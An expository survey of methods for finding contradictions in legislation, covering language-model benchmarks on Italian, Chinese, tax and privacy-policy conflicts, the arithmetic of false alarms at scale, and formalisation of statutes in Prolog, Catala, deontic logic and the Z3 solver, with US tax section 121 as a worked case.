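*Clash-of-Leges* takes its pairs from the Italian court's rulings. A pair counts as a conflict if the court struck down an article because it conflicted with another law or with the constitution. The other pairs come from rulings that rejected such a challenge, so someone had suspected a conflict in these too. The dataset contains 632 conflicts, in the original Italian and in machine-translated English.

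| Model | Italian precision | Italian recall | English precision | English recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 41% | 87% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 38% | 87% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the dataset | 84% | 65% | 88% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the dataset | 86% | 53% | 86% | 74% |

The two general models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, missed half or more of the conflicts. The models generally did better when the conflict was with an ordinary state law than with an article of the constitution. Constitutional articles are often too general to mention the subject in dispute. For example, the court struck down a scheme for settling disputes over fees for using the seashore because it breached the principle of equality.

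Few of these scores beat a program that always answers YES. The recall figures imply that 80 of the 127 test pairs were conflicts, so such a program would have had an F1 score of 77%. No model reached 77% in Italian, and the two trained models in the table barely passed it in English, with 78% and 79%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are now old, and current models would probably do better.

Such a test has a more direct use in China, where officials examine thousands of local and other subordinate provisions by hand each year to see whether they conflict with higher law. Zhao and colleagues built a dataset for this task, LCR-CN, with 6,995 annotated provisions. Each record pairs a subordinate provision with the higher law that governs it. The label is either "no conflict" or the type of conflict, which can concern responsibilities, conditions, sanctions or definitions.

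For each conflict, experts also wrote a minimal revision that removes it and leaves the rest of the provision unchanged. Such a revision would also help a reviewer, because comparing it with the original shows which words are supposed to cause the conflict.

In *TypedCSIP*, Liu and Tan (2026) used these revisions to train small classifiers, programs that choose a label without giving reasons. Their average F1 score across the five labels was about 84.5%, compared with about 83.5% for those trained without the revisions. The score is weak evidence of how often the classifiers raise false alarms, since only 122 of the 696 test records have no conflict.

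The test also resembles the training data, since 452 test records share both their higher law and their expert revision with a training record. Liu and Tan explain that different local provisions often break the same higher rule, so experts correct them in the same way. The classifiers scored higher on the remaining 244 records, but half of those have no conflict, so the two groups are hard to compare. A classifier that recognises familiar breaches could still save officials a lot of work.

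### Planted contradictions

Confirmed conflicts are scarce, so some researchers create artificial ones. *LegalWiz* uses 50 documents from an invented aerospace company. A model picks a specific factual sentence from a document, writes another that directly contradicts it, and inserts the new sentence into the same document or a different one. For example, one sentence makes unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information a breach of the agreement from March 1, and another postpones this to May 15.

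When GPT-4o compared pairs of sentences from different documents, it found 88% of the contradictions, but only 32% of the pairs it flagged were contradictory. Combining its answers with those of an older, smaller model raised precision to 66% and lowered recall to 76%. Even the combined system raised some false alarms that a careful reader would avoid. For example, it flagged a rule under which summaries go to the other side automatically "upon submission" and a rule that the lead counsel must approve them before submission, although a company can easily follow both.

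Planted contradictions are usually blunter than real ones. The *LegalWiz* prompt demands a direct contradiction and bans softening words such as "however" and "may". Conflicts in legislation can be much less obvious. One of the Italian cases concerned a region that calculated fees for hydroelectric plants without using the required measure, "average nominal power". To see the conflict, a reader has to know that the region's measure was a different one. The invented documents also come from a single company, so they don't test whether a model can apply priority rules between a constitution, a statute and a regulation. (Even so, people who read the documents noticed the planted contradiction only 43% of the time.)

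Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on contradictory facts rather than contradictory rules. They added sentences to 91 short US tax cases to make 108 contradictory versions. In one, Alice and Bob file both jointly and separately for 2017. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini for Alice's tax, it gave the original answer of $6,621 without mentioning any problem. When they asked whether the facts were consistent, it identified the contradiction.

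Four models, including GPT-5 mini, calculated tax well, and they gave the original answer in 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so much less often, but they also got most of the unaltered cases wrong. When asked to check the facts, the six models detected 68% to 83% of the contradictions and wrongly reported contradictions in 0% to 5.5% of the unaltered cases. Lawyers who ask a model ordinary questions therefore probably shouldn't expect it to point out conflicts in the law unprompted.

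The models could also answer that a necessary fact was missing, and they did so for 80% of the unaltered cases, even though all of those cases had known answers. The option seems sensible for a conflict audit, where a definition or an exception might be missing, but models may overuse it there too.

### Ten privacy policies

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on finding contradictions as well as judging them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the privacy policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok and WhatsApp, once with a simple prompt and once with a detailed prompt that defined a contradiction. Two of the researchers then checked the results and counted borderline cases as false.

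The models reported 120 contradictions, of which 18 were real. The table shows each combination of model and prompt. Its rows add up to slightly more than those totals because some contradictions appear in several rows.

| Model and prompt | Reported | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple | 35 | 6 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2, simple | 44 | 4 | 9% |
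| GPT-5.2, detailed | 19 | 5 | 26% |

Fifteen of the 18 real contradictions appeared in only one row, and none appeared in all four. This small overlap suggests, by capture-recapture reasoning, that the policies contain many more contradictions that neither model found. An older rule-based program did worse than either model, reporting five contradictions, all of them false.

The definition in the detailed prompt removed many false alarms. With the simple prompt, for example, one model flagged WhatsApp's policy because it names WhatsApp Ireland as the provider for European users but directs privacy inquiries to WhatsApp LLC in the United States. Some of the contradictions the researchers counted as real are debatable. TikTok's policy rules out sharing personal information for "cross-context behavioral advertising" but allows sharing it with business partners for purposes that include advertising.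 The researchers counted this as a contradiction because that advertising might include the cross-context behavioral kind.

The 15% precision was measured on privacy policies and may not apply to legislation. A single company writes its policy and can correct it at will, and courts have not spent decades reconciling its clauses. The definition would also fail on a statute, because it counts a contradiction whenever a policy denies collecting a broad category of data but admits collecting something within it. In legislation, a broad rule with a narrower exception is normal, so the same prompt would flag exceptions throughout a code.

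The need to define a conflict in the prompt probably does carry over, and so does the benefit of using more than one model or prompt. But each extra run adds false alarms, which matter much more when the corpus is large.

### Ten million pairs

Suppose a search leaves ten million candidate pairs, of which 1,000 really conflict. A model finds 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs, which would be a good result in any of these tests. Reviewers then receive 900 real conflicts and 99,990 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred reports is real. At 15 minutes per report, checking them all would take about 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

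In general, if *p* is the share of pairs that conflict, *r* is the model's recall and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then

precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When conflicts are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would find only 100 more real conflicts. For half the reported conflicts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

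A second filter can greatly reduce the reviewers' work. Suppose a second model with the same error rates checks everything the first one flagged. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it keeps 810 of the real conflicts and about 1,000 of the false alarms. Reviewers then need about 450 hours, but the second model has discarded 90 real conflicts. If the second model repeats half of the first model's false alarms, nearly 50,000 of them remain.

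| | Real conflicts | False alarms | Share real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 25,200 |
| Second filter, unrelated errors | 810 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 |
| Second filter, repeats half the false alarms | 810 | 49,995 | 1.6% | 12,700 |

Different language models tend to make the same mistakes, so the results of an audit that uses two of them will probably fall between the last two rows. A second filter with different information, such as the relevant definitions and exceptions, seems more promising than asking another model the same question.

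Existing tests are too small to measure false-alarm rates this low. Sadowski and Chudziak found that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged none of the 91 unaltered tax cases. The true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean 300,000 false alarms in the example. To show that a model's rate is below one in 10,000, researchers would need to test it on about 30,000 pairs that don't conflict and get no false alarms.

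How often a model wrongly flags a conflict also depends on which pairs it is given. The scores in *Clash-of-Leges* imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged 4 of the 47 Italian pairs that didn't conflict, or 9%. Those pairs came from real legal disputes, so they were harder than most pairs in a code. But a search picks out pairs that look as if they might conflict, so its candidates may be nearly as hard.

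### Missed conditions and invented citations

Models often leave out the conditions attached to a rule. In a study by Italiani and colleagues, a legal expert read 30 explanations, ten from each of three small models, and found that this was a common fault. One rule bars people with prison sentences of three years or more from becoming volunteer fishing wardens, but a model's explanation left out the three-year minimum. Without the minimum, the rule would seem to conflict with any provision that lets people with shorter sentences become wardens.

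Legal definitions cause a similar difficulty. In the tax cases, some planted sentences described a taxpayer with a child as having "no dependents". The four models that were best at calculating tax flagged only 30% to 59% of these, compared with 95% to 97% of the cases with joint and separate filing. But a child counts as a dependent only if it meets tests of age, residence and support, so both facts may be true. Sadowski and Chudziak therefore don't treat all of these as errors. A reviewer would need the definition to decide whether the facts conflict.

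Invented citations are mostly a problem when a model answers from memory. *CLaw* (2025), which tested models' knowledge of Chinese law, found that OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 frequently cited provisions that were repealed or did not exist. Repealed provisions may be the bigger problem for an audit, because a reviewer who looks one up will find a genuine text.

If the prompt supplies the text and asks for quotations, ordinary software can check that each quotation appears in that text. Aryal and colleagues did this for 1,504 sentences that the models had quoted from the privacy policies. Between 92% and 98% matched, depending on the model and prompt, and the rest were real sentences that the models had shortened or merged. This check can't detect bad reasoning based on accurate quotations.

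A leading question can also produce a bad argument. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that the models of the time often gave plausible answers to legal questions that had false premises. *Clash-of-Leges* uses a prompt for explaining why two articles conflict, which is reasonable for pairs a court has already decided. In an audit, the same prompt might produce a persuasive explanation of a conflict that doesn't exist. It would be safer to ask whether the provisions conflict and what would reconcile them.

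### Answers that change

The same model can give different answers to the same legal question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 hard questions from real cases and asked which party should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes switched parties when asked the same question again, even with randomness set to zero. These models are old, and the result doesn't show how often current ones change their answers.

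The wording of the prompt also affects the result. Yadamsuren and colleagues tried three prompting strategies, and GPT-4o detected the problem in section 121 of the US tax code with only one of them. Čiernik (2025), in *Schopnosť veľkých jazykových modelov logicky usudzovať*, tested ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other systems on five problems of legal logic. One came from a Slovak copyright act that was meant to stop customers from using a work they had commissioned unless they had a licence from the author. Because of a misplaced "only if", the literal text gives the right to use the work to customers who have no licence. Čiernik posed each problem in everyday language and in an expert prompt that asked for a logical analysis. All five systems made errors of logic, and their answers were more convincing only with the expert prompts.

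Small changes to the prompt seem to have little effect on the total number of contradictions reported. When Aryal and colleagues moved the general instructions into a separate part of the prompt and repeated their search, the models reported 124 contradictions instead of 120, though GPT-5.2's precision with the detailed prompt fell from 26% to 21%. Two runs with similar totals can still report different contradictions, so an auditor who repeats a run should compare the lists as well as the counts.

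Repeating a question is a simple way to find unstable answers, but it misses errors that the model makes consistently. Sadowski and Chudziak ran each tax calculation three times and checked whether the answers differed. For the four models best at calculating tax, the answers differed in only 11% to 35% of the contradictory cases, although most of the models ran with randomness set to zero. When asked directly whether the facts were consistent, the same models identified 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

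## Writing statutes in a language a computer can reason with

Formalisation means rewriting legal text in a logical or programming language with exact rules of inference. A computer program can then work out what the rules imply for a given set of facts. Unlike a language model, the program will generally give the same answer every time, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A reviewer still has to trust the translation, but it is a fixed text that other people can read and correct.

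### The British Nationality Act

In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into about 500 logical rules without expert legal help (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*). The rules use the logic of Prolog, a programming language in which rules have the form "A if B and C". For example, a person acquires citizenship on a given date if the person was born in the UK on that date, the act was already in force, and the person had a parent who was then a British citizen or settled in the UK.

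To decide whether Peter is a citizen, the program starts from the conclusion that he is and works backwards. It finds each rule that could make him a citizen, checks the rule's conditions, and asks the user for missing facts, such as who Peter's father is. It can then list the rules and facts behind its answer, so someone who disagrees can point to the one that is wrong. For a vague condition such as "good character", the team assumed the condition was met and qualified the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character".

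The team repeatedly had to change rules it had already written when it reached later sections of the act. Under the act a man is the father only of his legitimate children, but a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. The team therefore had to change "x is a parent of y" to "x is a parent of y on date z", and update every rule that mentioned parents. It also found a case that the drafters had apparently not foreseen. The act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK has a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". If someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies, the conclusion that the child is a citizen no longer holds, and the act makes no provision for that.

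The program was less suited to finding contradictions. Its rules can establish that someone is a citizen but never that someone is not. If every attempt to prove citizenship fails, the program treats the person as a non-citizen, a method called negation as failure. Two rules therefore can't produce opposite conclusions, however bad the drafting. Kowalski, a member of the team, later argued in *The Treatment* that programs can represent prohibitions as integrity constraints, which are conditions that the facts and rules together must not violate.

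### Rules with exceptions

In ordinary logic, new information never removes a conclusion. If no vehicle may enter the park and an ambulance is a vehicle, the ambulance may not enter. If we then add a rule that ambulances on duty may enter, it contradicts the ban instead of creating an exception to it. Any statement follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, including statements that have nothing to do with the park.

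Default logic avoids this with rules of the form "if *a* is true, and nothing known rules out *b*, conclude *c*". For example, a vehicle may not enter unless something shows that it is an ambulance on duty. If we later learn that it is one, the conclusion no longer follows. Prioritised default logic also ranks the rules. In defeasible logic, a stronger rule overrides a weaker one with the opposite conclusion. If neither rule is stronger, the usual versions draw neither conclusion, so anyone auditing laws with such a logic has to look for questions that get no answer.

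Drafters often use "subject to" and "despite" to show which rule takes priority over another. In *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law*, Lim, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) built both phrases into the language L4. Its software turns them into extra conditions on the weaker rule. In their invented example, cars may drive at 90 km/h on workdays and 130 km/h on highways. If the highway limit is subject to the workday limit, the software rewrites the highway rule to apply only on days that are not workdays.

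Lim and colleagues also try a version with three speed limits. The sports-car limit of 320 km/h prevails over the highway limit, the highway limit prevails over the workday limit, and the workday limit prevails over the sports-car limit. The software detects the circle and stops. A reader who compared the rules two at a time could easily miss it, because one rule clearly prevails in each pair.

### Catala

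Catala is a programming language for tax, benefits and other law that amounts to a calculation. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (*Catala*, 2021) based it on prioritised default logic and chose its keywords with lawyers. The person translating a law copies a paragraph of it into the program and writes the matching code directly below, so a lawyer can compare the two.

A general rule in Catala carries a condition, a consequence and a list of exceptions. The program checks the exceptions first:

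- If exactly one exception applies, the result is the value that exception gives.
- If two or more apply, the program stops with a conflict error.
- If none applies and the general condition is true, the result is the general consequence.
- If none applies and the general condition is false, the result is empty.

Suppose a statute grants $40 a month for heating to households with a child under five. Households that live above 1,000 metres get $60 instead, and households with a monthly income over $3,000 get $20. In slightly simplified Catala, this becomes:

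```
scope HeatingAllowance:
  definition allowance
    under condition child_under_five
    consequence equals $40
  exception definition allowance
    under condition child_under_five and altitude > 1000
    consequence equals $60
  exception definition allowance
    under condition child_under_five and income > $3,000
    consequence equals $20
```

| Household | Exceptions that apply | Result |
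|---|---|---|
| Child aged 3, 200 metres, income $2,000 | None | $40 |
| Child aged 3, 1,200 metres, income $3,500 | Both | Conflict error |
| Child aged 9, 200 metres, income $2,000 | None | Empty |

The household in the middle row is a witness case, and Catala's error message locates both definitions. A reviewer can look up the two sentences of the statute and see that neither specifies which amount a well-paid family in the mountains should get. The empty result for the last household is probably due to an omission in the translation rather than a gap in the law. The statute surely means that the family gets nothing, and the translator should have added a rule for that case.

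Both exceptions repeat the condition about the child, although the statute states it only once. Catala checks exceptions before the general condition, so without the repetition a childless couple at 1,200 metres would receive $60.

According to Merigoux and colleagues, a conflict error indicates either a programmer's mistake or a fatal flaw in the law. If another section says that the lower amount prevails, the translator can mark the income rule as an exception to the altitude rule, and the error disappears. The error also disappears if the translator invents that ranking to get the program working, but then the translation hides a real contradiction. In the 2021 design, Catala also reports a conflict when both exceptions give the same amount, even though the result for the family is the same under either one.

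Catala accepts the heating program and reports the conflict only when someone runs a case like the middle one. A solver can search for such cases, so nobody has to guess them.

### The fault in France's benefits simulator

Merigoux and colleagues also translated the rules for French family benefits, which take up 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program came to about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They compared its results with the government's online simulator on some test cases and found no differences. The simulator did not cover children in the custody of social services, so the researchers consulted its source code, part of the open-source project OpenFisca.

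There they found that the code omitted an exception. Article L755-12 lifts the income cap on benefits for families with one child in France's overseas territories, but OpenFisca still applied the cap. The error was in the program, not the law, and was corrected after the researchers reported it. Heydari and Leowald attribute the error to the family-benefits agency's production software, but Merigoux and colleagues describe it as an error in the OpenFisca simulator.

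The episode is good evidence that careful translation can expose mistakes in existing software. It provides little evidence about contradictions in legislation, since the law was consistent on this point.

### Dates and amounts

Legal calculations often depend on details that the text leaves out. Section 121, the US tax rule on home sales, requires two years of ownership and use within the previous five, but a year could mean 365 days or the time from one date to the same date in the next year. The 2021 version of Catala has no unit for years, so the translator has to choose a definition, and in this case a Treasury regulation sets a year at 365 days. Months are also ambiguous, since one month after January 31 could be the last day of February or the first of March, and Heydari and Leowald want every program to specify how it rounds.

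Most programming languages store decimals approximately, so 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. Even an error this small can put someone on the wrong side of an income limit. *CUTECat* (2024) explains that Catala uses exact numbers to avoid such errors.

It can be hard to establish which rule applied on a given date. South Korea replaced its test for small and medium enterprises in 2015, but a transitional provision let firms that qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 31, 2018. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote the test as a program and compared its results with the status that listed companies had disclosed, across 10,901 yearly records. Adding the transitional provision to the program raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

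The provision appears in the notes at the end of the decree, not in its main text, and the notes still include it years after it expired. An audit that ignored the notes would therefore misjudge some firms in 2017.

### Obligations and permissions

Catala calculates values and has no built-in way to express a duty. A translator can work around this by defining a variable for what a business must do with an invoice, with "keep" and "delete" as its possible values. Mrs Smith's four-year-old invoice would then trigger an ordinary conflict error.

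Deontic logic represents duties directly, using O(*p*) for "*p* is obligatory" and O(not *p*) for "*p* is forbidden". The standard version counts *p* as permitted whenever it is not forbidden, so it does not distinguish an explicit permission from the absence of a prohibition. It also assumes that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, which is awkward for an audit because the invoice rules contradict that assumption.

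The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a well-known paradox of deontic logic in 1963. In a version about tax returns, *f* stands for filing by March 31 and *a* for using form A:

| Rule or fact | In deontic logic |
|---|---|
| A trader must file by March 31. | O(*f*) |
| It must be the case that a trader who files by then uses form A. | O(if *f* then *a*) |
| If a trader does not file by then, she must not use form A. | If not *f*, then O(not *a*) |
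| Ms Jones has not filed by March 31. | Not *f* |

A reader would easily understand that Ms Jones has broken the filing rule and now needs a different form. But in standard deontic logic, the first two rows imply O(*a*), because whatever a duty requires is itself a duty. The last two rows imply O(not *a*), so Ms Jones is required both to use form A and not to use it.

Translating both conditional rules into the same form does not help. If the rule for punctual traders becomes "if *f*, then O(*a*)", it is true of Ms Jones only because ordinary logic counts any conditional with a false condition as true. If the rule for late traders becomes O(if not *f* then not *a*), it follows from the duty to file on time and so adds nothing.

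Many legal rules set out what someone must do after a breach, such as pay interest or a penalty. An audit based on standard deontic logic could therefore report many conflicts that no lawyer would consider conflicts. Later systems try to avoid this by tying each duty to the circumstances in which it arises, so a trader who is already late has only the duties that apply to late traders.

Heydari and Leowald propose adding obligations, permissions and prohibitions to Catala and letting one obligation trigger others. Without some restriction, such triggering would bring back the paradox, because Ms Jones's duty to file on time would trigger the duty to use form A even though she is already late.

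### Code written by language models

Translating law by hand is slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to translate about 15% of section 121, and they stopped before the subsection with the ambiguous phrase "whichever is applicable". The French tax code is about 3,500 pages long, and legislatures keep amending such codes, so researchers have turned to language models.

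An early attempt, *Large Language Models for Executable Tax Code Generation* (2024), found that documentation and better prompts helped models write Catala programs that compile, meaning the computer accepts them as valid code. The models still had many difficulties reasoning about tax law, because its meaning depends heavily on context.

For *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (2025), Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger collected 591 French provisions that lawyers and programmers had already translated into Catala. They used 89 of these as a test. For each one, GPT-4.1 received the legal text, the human translators' definitions of the relevant variables, and up to 16 similar provisions with their translations. The share of its code with valid syntax was 2.2% with no examples, 46.1% with one, and 88.8% with 16. The best models the researchers trained on the dataset reached 93.3%.

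The 88.8% shows only how often the code obeys Catala's grammar, though Heydari and Leowald cite it as evidence that automatic translation is feasible. Lorenzo and colleagues did not test whether the code gives correct results, partly because the existing tests cover whole programs and not single provisions. They measured how closely the code resembled the human version, but that is a poor substitute. One model lost marks for writing "up to and including April 30" where the human had written "before May 1", which means the same thing.

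Some of the errors are serious. One trained model wrote a housing-benefit rule that lasted until the end of December 2023, while the human version ended on September 30. If a new amount took effect on October 1, Catala would report a conflict from October through December that the law itself does not contain. In another example, the model left out an exception that began with "except in the case of". Lorenzo and colleagues conclude that such code could help people who translate law into code but is often far from good enough to calculate a country's taxes.

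Newer models do much better, at least on tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn 26 US tax forms and their instructions into a program of more than 10,000 lines. They tested each program on unseen returns written by accountants. In the table, a return counts as correct only if every line is right. In self-debugging, the model revises its program after seeing the results of practice returns. With targeted repair, it rewrites only the lines that came out wrong.

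| Model (2025 forms) | No program, model calculates | Program, first attempt | After self-debugging | After targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |

GPT-6 was far more accurate when it wrote a program than when it calculated the returns itself. Web search raised the accuracy of its own calculations to 66%, which was still much lower. But a single mistake in a program can make many returns wrong. GPT-5.5, an older model, got 91% of the lines right for 2024 but only 35% of the returns, mainly because it mistranslated the line that calculates the refund. The test returns exercised only about 73% of the programs' branches, so even a perfect score leaves parts of a program untested.

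Tax forms are easier to translate than statutes because officials have already interpreted the law and arranged it as a calculation. Sarah Lawsky, who has worked on Catala, told Communications of the ACM that tax software "does not formalize statutes in a meaningful way". A form has to give one answer, so it usually leaves out any contradiction in the statute. The results therefore show that models can write large, accurate legal programs, but not that they can preserve a statute's contradictions.

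Models disagree more when they work from the legislation itself. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models translate ten EU provisions and found many cases where the translations gave different results. For example, the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans police from using a system that sorts people by race from biometric data. Legal commentators disagree about that too, so at least some of the variation comes from the law rather than the models' mistakes.

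A consistent translation can also be wrong. Sileno and Marino, in *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*, had models translate 48 simple scenarios into a formal language, back into English, and into the formal language again. GPT-5 mini's two formal versions matched best when its prompt contained only a technical description of the language, but with those prompts its English text also differed most from the original.

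### What has been formalised

Governments have mostly formalised laws they already need to apply by calculation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that France's public finance administration has used Catala for parts of its tax law, and that New South Wales turned its Community Gaming Regulation into code in 2020. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018. Taxes, benefits and pensions suit this approach because their rules depend largely on dates, amounts and family relationships. None of these projects covers a country's whole body of law.

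Translations of statutes into code still largely exclude rules that call for judgment. The translation of the British Nationality Act left out some decisions at the Secretary of State's discretion, along with offences and amendments to other acts. Bae gives the example of a German rule that hospitals must treat a minimum number of patients to offer certain procedures. A program can compare a hospital's numbers with the minimum, but it cannot calculate whether an insurer has "justified substantial doubts" about the hospital.

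A program can miss contradictions between separate acts when their translations use different terms for the same thing. If one team translates the tax rules and calls a document an "invoice", while another translates the privacy rules and calls it a "customer record", no program will find that the two sets of rules conflict until someone adds that some customer records are invoices. Vernie and Grabmair needed a language model to match the concepts even when all nine translations were of the same provision.

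## Using a solver to find a case the rules decide two ways

A solver takes a list of formulas with unknowns, such as the altitude and income of a family claiming the heating allowance, and looks for values that make every formula true.

If some values make all the formulas true, the solver returns an example. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas *x* > 0 and *x* + *y* < 0, for which a solver might return *x* = 0.9 and *y* = −2. If we add a third formula, *y* > 0, no values work and the solver reports "unsatisfiable". It can also return an unsatisfiable core, which is a small set of formulas that can't all be true together. Here the core contains all three formulas, because any two can be true together.

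No method can settle every formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Khoja and colleagues therefore use only simpler kinds of formula, such as sums and comparisons of numbers, for which a solver can in principle always reach an answer.

### Two ways to put the question

The invoice rules need only three lines:

```
1. If the invoice is under 5 years old, the business keeps it.
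2. If it names a customer and is at least 3 years old,
   the business does not keep it.
3. The invoice names a customer and is 4 years old.
```

The solver treats each condition as a switch that is on or off. Line 3 sets "names a customer" to on, and an age of four sets both "under 5" and "at least 3" to on. Line 1 then requires "keeps it" to be on, while line 2 requires it to be off. The solver reached this conflict without guessing, so it has no guesses to change and returns "unsatisfiable".

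On larger problems, the solver has to guess. When a guess leads to a clash, the solver goes back, records the combination that failed and avoids it from then on. A separate part of the program handles the arithmetic and rules out, for example, an invoice that is both under three years old and over five.

These lines ask whether the business can meet all its duties in a given case, so someone has to supply the case. Without line 3, the solver would return something like a one-year-old invoice that the business keeps, which is correct but useless to an auditor. To make the solver find the case, we can turn the duties themselves into unknowns:

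```
1. "Must keep" is true exactly when the invoice is under 5 years old.
2. "Must delete" is true exactly when it names a customer
   and is at least 3 years old.
3. "Must keep" and "must delete" are both true.
```

Now the formulas are satisfiable, and the solver might return a witness case, such as a three-year-old invoice that names a customer. A reviewer has to know which question the auditor asked, because "unsatisfiable" indicated a conflict in the first version and "satisfiable" indicates one in the second.

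The lines need to say "exactly when". With only "if", nothing would stop the solver from returning a ten-year-old invoice and setting both duties to true. But "exactly when" also means that no other rule requires the business to keep or delete invoices, so someone has to rewrite the line each time the audit adds such a rule.

A similar query can find a rule that nobody can use. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, describes a US tax credit that Congress created in 2017. In some circumstances the credit depended on a person earning less than the "exemption amount", but Congress set that amount to $0 in the same law. Earnings can't be below zero, so a solver would return "unsatisfiable" if asked to find someone who met the condition. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, fixed the mistake after the law passed. Lawsky argues that simple tests of a formalised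 draft would have caught it before the vote.

The answer also depends on how the translator reads the rules. Suppose one provision says to pay $10 and another says to pay $20. No payment can satisfy both if the amounts are exact, but a payment of $20 does if they are minimums. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, uses this example to show how lawyers routinely reconcile provisions that would contradict each other in plain logic.

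A reviewer can check a witness case by putting its values into the rules, without knowing how solvers work. If the solver finds no case, it has ruled out every case that the formulas can describe, including conflicts that need three rules, like those about the shop's weekend opening. Neither a similarity search nor a language model can guarantee this. However, the result covers only the formulas, so the solver will miss any conflict that the translation left out.

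### Section 121 in full

The conflict in the US tax rule on home sales has become the standard test for this kind of work. GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code* gives the official text of section 121, and four of its parts matter here:

- Subsection (a) excludes the gain from a home sale if the taxpayer owned and used the home for at least two of the previous five years.
- Subsection (b)(1) limits the exclusion to $250,000.
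- Subsection (b)(2) covers joint returns. Under (A), the limit is $500,000 if either spouse meets the ownership requirement, both meet the use requirement, and neither has used the exclusion on another sale within two years. Under (B), other couples add up the limits each spouse would have had "if such spouses had not been married".
- Subsection (c) helps people who fall short because of a new job, bad health or certain unforeseen circumstances. It reduces the limit under (b)(1) or (b)(2), "whichever is applicable", in proportion to the part of the two years they completed.

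The couple in Lawsky's example sell the house because of the wife's job. She has lived there for only 12 months, so they don't meet the use requirement in (A).

One reading therefore starts from (B) and treats the spouses as if they were single. The husband's limit is the full $250,000. The wife completed 12 of the 24 months, so her limit is half that, or $125,000. Together they can exclude up to $375,000.

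The other reading starts from (c), under which the ownership and use requirements of subsection (a) "shall not apply" to such a sale. If those requirements don't apply, the couple arguably have not failed (A), and their limit is the joint $500,000, scaled by 12/24 to $250,000. On a gain of $400,000, the couple would pay tax on $25,000 under the first reading and on $150,000 under the second. On a gain of $200,000, they would pay no tax under either reading.

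When Yadamsuren and colleagues describe the case they give the alternative to $375,000 as $500,000, but their table of results gives $250,000. The figures differ because the second reading is incomplete. Subsection (c) counts the time that "the taxpayer" owned and used the home, and a couple is two people with different amounts of time. The joint limit depends on how one combines them:

| Time counted for the couple | Fraction of two years | Joint limit |
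|---|---|---|
| The wife's | 12/24 | $250,000 |
| The average, counting the husband's as 24 months | 18/24 | $375,000 |
| The husband's | 24/24 | $500,000 |

*Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages* (Lawsky 2026) contains the original analysis. In Marks's account of it, one reading reduces the spouses' limits separately, and the other reduces a $500,000 limit for the couple together but leaves the fraction undetermined. Her code tries all three ways of combining the spouses' time, so the possible results of the joint reading include $250,000 and $500,000.

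The average always gives the same result as the separate limits, provided nobody is credited with more than 24 months, because half the total time multiplied by $500,000 equals the total time multiplied by $250,000. So whether section 121 contains a conflict depends on a choice the statute leaves open.

The usual priority rules don't resolve the conflict because, as Marks points out, Congress enacted the section all at once, its parts are equally specific, and they belong to a single scheme. A court might still reject the version that counts only the shorter time, because it can produce absurd results. If the wife had lived in the house for one month, the joint limit would be $20,833, although the husband could have excluded $250,000 if he had stayed single.

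### Lawsky's two tools

Lawsky wrote both readings as formulas for Z3, a solver developed at Microsoft Research. The unknowns are the periods of ownership and use, any earlier exclusions, and the gain. Z3 searches for values of these unknowns for which the two readings give different amounts. The same method would work for any phrase with two known readings.

Catala makes the programmer rank rules that might clash, which keeps contradictions out of the code. Lawsky wants programming languages for law to do this because statutes do contain contradictions. Lawsky argues that a contradiction in a statute, unlike one in ordinary logic, just means that somebody with authority has to give further guidance, and a programmer usually has no such authority. The program should therefore follow whatever resolution Congress, the courts or an agency has chosen. Where nobody has chosen, Marks reports, Lawsky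 thinks the code should flag the problem and set out the alternatives.

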